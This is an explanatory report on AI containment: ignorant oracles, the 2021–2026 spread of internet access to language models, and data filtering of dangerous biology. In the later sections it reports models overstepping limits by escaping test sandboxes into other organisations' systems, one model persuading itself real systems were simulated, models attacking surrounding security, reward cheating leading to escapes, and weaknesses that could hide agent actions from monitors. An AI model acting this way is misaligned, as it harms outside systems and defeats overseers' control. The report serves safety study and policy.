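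That ranking is low because keepers can measure the information in an oracle's answers but not in their own questions. A choice among three answers carries at most 1.6 bits, so a hundred answers carry at most 160. If the oracle gives probabilities to three figures, each answer can carry about ten bits. The input is harder to measure because a question may reveal far more than its author intended. The information in a message depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. No general method can compute that length. A superintelligence would estimate it better than its keepers could, so they might reveal a great deal without ever finding out.

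Even the information that keepers can estimate adds up quickly. English carries roughly one bit per letter once its redundancy is removed, so a hundred questions a day, each a thousand letters long, would give the oracle about 100,000 bits a day. In six weeks it would receive as many bits as the first picture in Yudkowsky's story contained, all in human language and about human concerns. Resetting the oracle after each run prevents it from accumulating this information, but also from learning anything useful from earlier questions.

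Keeping an oracle ignorant works much better when it cannot infer the missing fact. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest asking questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random sample of the answers. The keepers must choose the sample after the oracle has replied. If they choose by rolling dice, even a superintelligence that knows everything about them cannot know beforehand which answers they will check. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the whole set are wrong.

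The same paper describes one case where limiting input does help. Keepers could put a question to several oracles that cannot communicate and do not know one another's motives. A lie would succeed only if every oracle told the same one, so they may have to tell the truth. The oracles must be kept ignorant of each other, but they can know as much chemistry or economics as the question requires.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed asking an oracle only "safe questions", which a human could answer without help from a superintelligence, and restricting its possible replies. Such questions can still be worth asking. Suppose engineers have two battery designs and know that only one can be made to work. Developing either one takes three years, and they find out only at the end whether it works. If they choose at random, they will need four and a half years on average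 to produce a working battery. A truthful oracle could cut that to three with a one-bit answer. If the oracle lies, they will need six years, the same as if they had picked the wrong design first by chance.

The oracle can do only limited harm here because the engineers worked out both options themselves. An oracle that designed a third battery could help them much more, but they would then have to trust a design they might not understand. Asking safe questions also does little to keep the oracle ignorant, since even from a question about batteries it may learn something about the people who want them. Most of the protection comes from how little the oracle can say.

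### The price of ignorance

All these proposals face the trade-off that Sotala and Yampolskiy described, in which an AI that does not know humans exist is less able to manipulate them but also less useful. A system that designs medicines has to know about human bodies, and one that advises a government has to know how people respond to taxes and threats.

A machine that only proves theorems could know very little about people. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, describes an oracle that would report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Such a system might be safe, but Arbital's writers "can't see how to use that capability to save the world". That is a demanding test, and the oracle could fail it and still be very useful to mathematicians, but it would not do what most customers want. Restricting what an AI knows is therefore most attractive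 for technical work that needs few facts about people.

Keeping a superintelligence ignorant limits the means it can find but doesn't change its aims, so some of the danger remains. Yudkowsky warned in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a very powerful optimiser that doesn't share its makers' values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought people probably already had a good idea of how to restrict an oracle, so further study of restriction would bring only minor gains. They saw more room for improvement in the oracle's motives. Yudkowsky persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to release him when he role-played a boxed AI, but he already knew a lot about people.

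Ignorance also affects what the keepers can learn about their AI. An AI that doesn't know it is being watched has no reason to fake its behaviour, so what it does is good evidence of how it acts in its own world, but poor evidence of how it would treat humans, whom it has never heard of. To find that out, the keepers have to tell it that humans exist, and they can't reliably make it forget unless they reset it. Chalmers suggested lowering the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later access to the real world. Each stage would give the keepers more evidence but remove some of their protection.

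Yampolskiy thought the keepers should never release the AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. But in a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Chalmers disagreed about release. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

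Keeping an AI system ignorant could protect its keepers substantially if it is about as clever as they are, especially if they ask few questions, keep them technical and reset the system each time. Ignorance could stop the system from learning whom to deceive or which answers somebody will check. The protection would probably shrink as the system became more capable, because it could infer more from each question. With a superintelligence, the keepers could not reliably tell how much protection they had left, so they would be unwise to rely on its ignorance unless they also had good evidence about its motives.

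## Internet access for language models, 2021 to 2026

From 2021, companies that build language models connected them to the internet step by step. The thought experiments about confined superintelligence assumed a builder who wanted to keep the machine cut off, whereas these companies mostly wanted to connect theirs. Network access is therefore a good test of the claim that somebody will connect the AI anyway. But in the summer of 2026, AIs under test reached other organisations' computers, and two leading companies disconnected some of their own systems.

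### A language model with a browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that could look things up on the web. The model worked entirely in text. At each step it received the question, part of the current web page and a short record of its progress, and it replied with a command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or saving a passage. A program carried out the command and gave the model the next piece of text. After at most 100 steps, the model wrote an answer based on the passages it had saved.

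WebGPT learned to browse from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. OpenAI also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The largest version of WebGPT attempted each question 64 times and submitted the answer that the second model rated highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit, the discussion site that most of the questions came from, 69% of the time.

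These results fit the premise that an AI is less useful without the web, but they don't isolate the web's contribution. WebGPT also beat plain GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions, but plain GPT-3 lacked both web access and WebGPT's training on human examples and preferences.

Nakano and colleagues warned that a model with live web access and the ability to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training could reward it for doing so. They judged the risk from WebGPT's access to be very low because it could only send searches to Microsoft's Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to get around those limits. But they thought developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them live web access, even during training.

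The restriction to existing links was a little weaker than it sounds. Following a link is not supposed to change anything on a website, but it can log a user out or delete a file if the site is carelessly built.

### The dispute over WebGPT

Some researchers who worry about AI risk thought OpenAI should not have built WebGPT. They worried more about what the research would lead to than about what GPT-3 could do online. A model rewarded for what it achieves on the open internet may learn to use whatever means it finds there, and its supervisors cannot notice or undo every effect. The critics also expected other developers to follow OpenAI's example.

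OpenAI trained a version of WebGPT on the live web by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Nakano and colleagues left that version out of their main tests because RL added little benefit when combined with picking the best of many attempts. Developers have since come to rely on RL to train models that use tools, so the criticism applies more to later systems than to WebGPT.

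Jacob Hilton, who led the project, discussed the concern in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He thought it worth taking seriously but found the case for it weak. He argued that a more capable AI needs less access to the outside world to do harm, so a restriction has to be severe to make much difference, and severe restrictions make research expensive. He preferred to assess the risks of each project beforehand and to monitor the model. He also thought early work with connected models could help by revealing problems while the stakes were low.

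The escapes of 2026 support Hilton's claim that capable models need less access, but his conclusion is less certain. A moderate restriction that protects people from this year's model may be worth having even if it won't protect them from next year's. Such a restriction would matter most in a period Hilton mentioned, when AIs can do serious damage but cannot yet escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. By 2026 the leading models were roughly at that stage, though they could sometimes escape. Habits of open access formed earlier could make a period like this more dangerous, but Hilton did not find this argument persuasive.

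Other defenders of WebGPT argued that a model loses so much usefulness without internet access that a builder would do better to connect a slightly less capable one. That may well be the safer way to get a given amount of work done, but it offers no protection if builders connect their models and also keep making them more capable, as they did.

### How long the connection took

Facebook's AI researchers connected a language model to the internet before OpenAI did. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (July 2021) describes a chatbot that sent queries to a real search engine and used the results in its replies. The chatbot had less freedom than OpenAI's WebGPT, which could choose links and move around a page.

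Both were research projects. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without browsing, so it had no information about events after its training unless a user supplied it. Ten weeks later, Microsoft introduced a chatbot that was built on an OpenAI model and could search the web through Bing. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which allowed ChatGPT to read web pages and use other companies' online services. Both products started with limited numbers of users, but web access had gone from a research prototype to the best-known chatbots in about 15 months, or 20 months counting from Facebook's paper.

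Developers next gave internet access to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without someone directing each step. In May 2025 OpenAI introduced Codex, an agent that writes software on OpenAI's computers, without internet access. On 3 June, Willison (2025) reported in *Codex agent internet access* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that users could now let Codex go online. Altman advised people to read about the risks carefully. In its documentation, OpenAI warned of prompt injection, in which instructions in a web page's text hijack the agent, and of the theft of code or passwords.

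OpenAI undid its own restriction, whereas in the postponement argument a later builder does so. It began connecting ChatGPT to the internet about four months after launch, and Codex less than three weeks after launch. Competition may have sped this up, but demand from OpenAI's own customers was a sufficient reason.

Among AI developers, Anthropic came closest to holding back web access. Its chatbot Claude had no web search until March 2025, two years after Microsoft's chatbot got it. The delay may not have been due to caution, since a search product also takes time and money to build. During those two years Claude exposed its users to fewer of the dangers of web access, but the general danger from connected chatbots grew about as much as it would have anyway, because Microsoft and OpenAI did not wait.

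The forecast that somebody would lift the restriction on network access quickly proved correct. Turning a prototype into a product took roughly fifteen months. It is harder to tell from the record what a serious effort to hold back would have achieved, because the leading developers never agreed to one. A joint restriction might have lasted longer, but one laboratory could have gained little by withholding its work, since two had published connected models within five months of each other.

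### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

The news led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were supposed to run without an internet connection, but an outside organisation's test environment had one by mistake. In August AISI reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the model was meant to have internet access.

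Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios adds that Meta also saw models escape from sandboxes in internal testing.

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI have different implications for restricting network access. Anthropic's models did not have to break through a barrier, so actually closing the connection would probably have prevented the harm. This supports the idea that an AI without network access is less dangerous while the restriction lasts. OpenAI's models, however, got past a real barrier. Barriers are least reliable against models that are good at hacking, which is the skill OpenAI was testing.

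Repeating a test makes an escape more likely. Anthropic notes that hacking tests push models to be persistent and creative, and that testers run these tests many thousands of times. If a model escapes in one run in ten thousand, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in five thousand runs is 39%.

In Anthropic's incidents, the testers also falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. When Claude found evidence that the systems it had reached were real, it may have interpreted that evidence in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of one case, in which Mythos 5 worked out that its next step would harm real systems unless its surroundings were simulated, and then convinced itself that they were.

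Chalmers hoped that an AI that knew only a simulated world would be safer, but that depends on the AI actually being cut off from the real world. A connected AI that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do if it knew it was not. Anthropic has not established how much its models knew, but it now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than tell the model that it has no access.

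According to the letter from Casar's office, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, about three months before the company discovered it. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

### What the companies switched off

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

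OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to find unknown security flaws and attack well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown. The company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

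In September a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has since barred internet access while training its most advanced models.

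| Restriction | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest RL run | Until 28 August | Training resumed under new security requirements |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work resumed after a search for escape routes |
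| OpenAI: internet access while training those models | From 1 October | Still in force in late October |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Ended by 31 August | Tests resumed under new rules for testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for most | Some remained paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic: internet access in hacking tests | No end date | Off by default, with exceptions |

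None of these measures cut ordinary customers off from the web. Anthropic's rules for testers exempt customers whose models have the usual safeguards, and OpenAI's pauses applied to research and internal use. The restricted models were unreleased, often had some safeguards removed, and did not yet earn money from the public. The companies could therefore disconnect some of their most dangerous systems and keep the main commercial benefit of web access.

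OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pauses but gave no figure. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and the monitoring has continued now that training has resumed. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, before it knew about the incidents, so that move did not result from the summer's pauses.

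Halting outside testing also means people know less about what unreleased models can do. OpenAI's restrictions delayed some of its safety research too, and the company prioritized that research when it moved projects to more secure systems.

The competitive disadvantage is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It added that the two companies might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training, so the two companies differed less than they had appeared to.

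OpenAI's two main pauses add up to 25 days. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, so the pauses amount to 12% to 20% of that lead. OpenAI's closest rivals trail by much less, so 25 days might matter more against them.

### What the pauses achieved

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on large RL runs. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so part of its fix was to extend those protections to research. It also separated risky work more thoroughly from the internet, so that a single breach should no longer be enough to get a model online.

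In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. A misbehaving agent might therefore continue for about an hour even if everything works as planned. For its tests, Anthropic built a detector that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

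Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems. Models had exploited configuration mistakes, but without compromising anything outside. This is fairly good news, though it depends on automated monitors having caught any incidents.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run after its August repairs, and the September incident occurred less than a month later. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, some of which gave them a route to the live internet. The two-week pause had therefore left serious weaknesses in place, and the September pause helped OpenAI find more of them.

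OpenAI said that agents could not trivially exploit any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors. Outsiders have some reason to be cautious about that assurance. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, which assess the safety of AI systems, reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

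The search for escape routes also helped people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that the search uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used in much web software, and that Brotli's developers have released corrected versions. Anyone who installs one is safer from attack by any AI or human hacker. Most of the other repairs reduce only the threat from OpenAI's or Anthropic's own models.

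Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to the models' misbehavior. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 of its training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that cheating in training can produce this kind of conduct, although Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the sole cause of the real incidents.

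If the explanation is right, repairing the training could protect people even after a model goes back online. Anthropic had begun that work before the summer. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, which it fixed before using those environments again. The later incidents still happened, and Anthropic attributes them partly to flaws it had missed. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour.

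OpenAI reports a large improvement in Astra's conduct. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. It also attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pauses can explain only part of the improvement.

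### Temporary and standing restrictions

The postponement argument is weakest against a short restriction meant to give a company time for repairs. The restriction doesn't have to outlast the competition, and rivals have little time to exploit it. Afterward, the company can reconnect its model and keep the better monitoring, corrected software and improved training environments. How much the pause helps then depends on how good the repairs are, and the September incident showed that OpenAI's first repairs were inadequate.

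A company should end a pause in training only after checking that the repair works. Anthropic sensibly kept some training environments paused until people could review them individually. OpenAI searched its systems for escape routes before it resumed training on 1 October, but three weeks later the outside reviewers had still not verified its fixes. OpenAI may have been right to restart, but outsiders have less evidence for that than if the verification had come first.

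OpenAI's ban on internet access in advanced training and Anthropic's default of no internet in hacking tests are more likely to withstand pressure to lift them than a ban on web access for customers would have been. Developers can train a model to browse using stored copies of web pages, which cannot carry messages to the outside world. But stored pages go out of date and do not respond as real websites do, so developers will sometimes want to see how a model behaves online before they release it. Anthropic already allows exceptions, and says it will work with testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

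A ban on internet access that applies only during training protects the public from an unfinished model that may lack its final safeguards. Once customers have the model and it can browse, they depend on its training and on monitoring. The ban also covers only the company that adopts it, so other developers can still train their models online. Nakano and colleagues recommended something close to this ban in 2021, when they argued that developers should meet a higher burden of proof for connecting more capable models to the internet, even during training. OpenAI adopted the ban almost five years later, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

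## Language models trained without dangerous biology

Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data changes what the model itself knows, so the protection is meant to last longer than cutting its internet connection, which whoever runs the model can restore in minutes. Lasting protection matters most for open-weight models, since their developers can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies.

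O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological weapons. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open-weight models, and first released their results in August 2025. They used specialist knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself as a stand-in for dangerous material.

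### How the filter chooses documents

The training data contained more than 400 million documents, far too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered them in two stages. They had a language model list about 6,000 terms typical of specialist papers on the subject. A simple program then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. It flagged fewer than 10% of the documents.

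In the second stage, a small AI model called a classifier processed the flagged documents. It had been trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a document was to belong to the unwanted category, and it rejected documents that scored above a threshold. The first stage would not flag an essay on Albert Camus. It might flag a public health leaflet for its vocabulary, but the classifier would probably let the leaflet through. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

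The main experiments compared two filters. The strong filter deleted every flagged document without running it through the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The weak filter was identical in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

Both filters were designed to delete too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) criticises a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents. The filter removed over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. A developer could accept that loss if the model's general abilities did not suffer.

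### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are short fragments of text. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, because a little of the remaining text was repeated to replace what was deleted. Any large difference between them should therefore come from the missing documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the unwanted knowledge with a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They therefore made two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second presents each answer separately and records which one the model assigns the highest probability, so the model cannot compare the options. Guessing would score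 25% on either version.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers shown separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance only when the test presented the answers separately. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of the remaining advantage.

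The unfiltered model was not an expert either. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the original public test, then used the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments. The results show that filtering can remove a modest amount of specialist knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about how well it would work on a model that would otherwise have a great deal.

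Filtering barely reduced the models' general ability. The strong filter lowered the score on a broad academic exam by 1.7 percentage points, and the model with the weak filter did slightly better than the unfiltered one on average. Most customers would hardly notice the restriction, though some biologists might, so competitors would gain little by leaving their own models unfiltered.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

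Developers add most safeguards after pretraining, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A related method, unlearning, tries to erase knowledge the model already has. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that such methods are fragile because an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pretraining. The knowledge usually remains in a model that refuses to answer. Somebody who has the weights only needs to undo the refusal, a single behavior that covers many facts, whereas they would have to train a filtered model on documents that contain the facts.

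O'Brien and colleagues showed the difference by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. One model had been protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. Its score on the biology questions soon recovered. It can hardly have learned the answers from the articles, so it must have still contained them after circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores did not change.

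The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the scientific papers that the test questions came from, which is about the most helpful material an attacker could have. EleutherAI's shorter article, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, reports that all the models improved. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still had noticeably less knowledge than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking failed after a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resists tampering more than ten times as well as the best earlier methods.

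They concede that 300 million tokens is a small amount, about 1/1,800 of the text the models had already been trained on. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect good documents to be harder to obtain than computing power. The makers of the public test reported spending more than $200,000 on its questions and documents, which were all fairly harmless. A collection of truly dangerous documents might require much rarer expertise, although nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

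Filtering looks weaker on another measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with about one billion parameters, needed about 100,000 tokens, or one three-thousandth of the amount in O'Brien's experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, which is probably quicker than learning enough facts to answer questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that undoing a filter generally takes 300 million tokens.

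Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make the deleted material harder to relearn. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the deleted documents. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, roughly twenty times as many as with filtering alone. Its general abilities suffered little.

### Information supplied in the context

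Filtered models can still use information given to them in context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and asked each question with and without the summary in the model's context. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it.

The result shows that a model can still use a document about a subject that was removed from its training data. But this was an easy reading test, with questions meant to be trivial for any non-expert who had the summary, so it doesn't show that a filtered model could guide somebody through a long and difficult project.

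Filtering removes documents from a model's training data but not from their original source, which for most pretraining data is the public internet. A user can still find the documents there and give them to the model, and a model with a search tool can find them itself.

Filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and against uses where the model would have to recall the information without help. It also helps when documents containing the information are no longer easy to find.

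Circuit breaking worked better here, because it stopped the models from using the forbidden information even when the answer was in the context. But fine-tuning removes it more easily than the other safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also gave them the documents, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and give it documents.

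The developer of a closed model is in a better position, because it controls the fine-tuning and can inspect the text that passes through the context. EleutherAI points out that such a developer could even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information supplied in its context. The developer could leave a subject out of the model's training and then give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database on it.

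### Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies

Two companies published related work in the same month as O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic researchers removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They trained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered model scored 30.8% on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the unfiltered model scored 33.7%. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose.

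Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. By the same calculation, O'Brien's filters reduced the advantage on multiple-choice questions by 42% to 50%. The two results are therefore closer than "33%" and "near chance" suggest. Neither study tested a model that would have had much dangerous knowledge without filtering.

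Chen and colleagues also compared six methods of recognising harmful documents on artificial examples. The most accurate was a large language model given written instructions, but when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the unfiltered one. They suggest that the filter failed because the artificial examples were too unlike real documents. They did not test whether fine-tuning or documents in the context could restore the missing knowledge.

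OpenAI's study was much less encouraging about filtering. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the company's open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data for hazardous biological knowledge and had also cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

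| Study | What the developers removed | Comparison | Effect on unwanted knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents flagged for specialist terms | Same model with and without filtering | Large, but smaller on multiple-choice questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents that a classifier judged harmful | Same model with and without filtering | Moderate |
| Wallace and colleagues | About half of several biology datasets, plus an undisclosed amount of hazardous text | Two different models | None visible |

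The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI halved the biology data, while the others tried to remove a subject completely. Suppose a fact appears in ten documents. If a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is about 0.1%. If a filter instead catches 98% of the documents containing the fact, and its errors are independent, the chance is 82%. For a fact that appears in a hundred documents, the same filter has a 13% chance of removing them all.

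OpenAI also compared two models that may have differed in many other ways. If the data for o4-mini had passed through a similar filter for hazardous text, the comparison would measure only the effect of halving the remaining biology, not the effect of the filter. The tests were different too, and included troubleshooting experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory methods, which may depend more on reasoning and general biology than on a few specialist facts.

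In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude from such results that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how a developer does it. They find it hard to be more precise because companies seldom disclose how much data they removed or how. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies keep these details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. An outsider who hears that a company has filtered its data therefore can't tell whether its approach was more like O'Brien's experiment or OpenAI's.

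Wallace and colleagues also assessed the general threat by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable in biology as they could make it, including with a web browser. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. On most of the tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. OpenAI decided to release the model partly because of these results.

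Given that comparison, a perfect filter would have reduced the threat from gpt-oss but done little about the threat from open-weight models in general. Someone who wanted help could have used a model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba instead.

### Larger models

A larger model may make better use of any dangerous information that a filter misses, or may work out the removed facts from related ones. Rathi and Radford tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, again using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens. Deleting tokens can remove a medical phrase from an article about farming and leave the rest.

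Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Deleting whole documents from the training data left the largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. Deleting only individual tokens lowered that fraction to 1/7,000. If the computing power a developer used for training grew fivefold each year, deleting documents would delay the model's medical ability by about two years and deleting tokens by about five and a half. Both delays would be much longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones, but they assume that nobody fine-tunes the model or gives it medical documents.

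Filtering opened a wider gap in the larger models, but they also needed less fine-tuning to recover the missing ability, as a share of the computing power used in pretraining. An attacker would therefore need a smaller fraction of the developer's computing power to restore that ability in a larger model.

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have since tested an alternative to filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model that stores what it learns about a sensitive subject in a separate group of artificial neurons, which the developer can delete for most users and keep for trusted ones. In tests on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the group worked about as well as filtering, and the gap between models with and without the group widened with size. Models with the group deleted also resisted a small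 amount of malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did.

This method could make restriction more commercially attractive, because a developer could sell the full version to hospitals and laboratories without training a second model. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, so they provide little evidence of how the models would perform on practical tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and it warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely connected to general knowledge for either method to separate them.

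All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Moonshot's tests of the much more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro concern hacking, not biology. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. They also cite evidence that language models can combine scattered hints in their training data into knowledge that no single document contains. Yudkowsky argues that a clever mind could infer what its keepers had withheld. This is much more plausible for a filtered language model than for a machine with a webcam, because the language model still reads an enormous amount of ordinary chemistry and biology.

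Filtering also seems to work only against some dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and delete, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to trick into producing toxic text.

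### O'Brien's second thoughts

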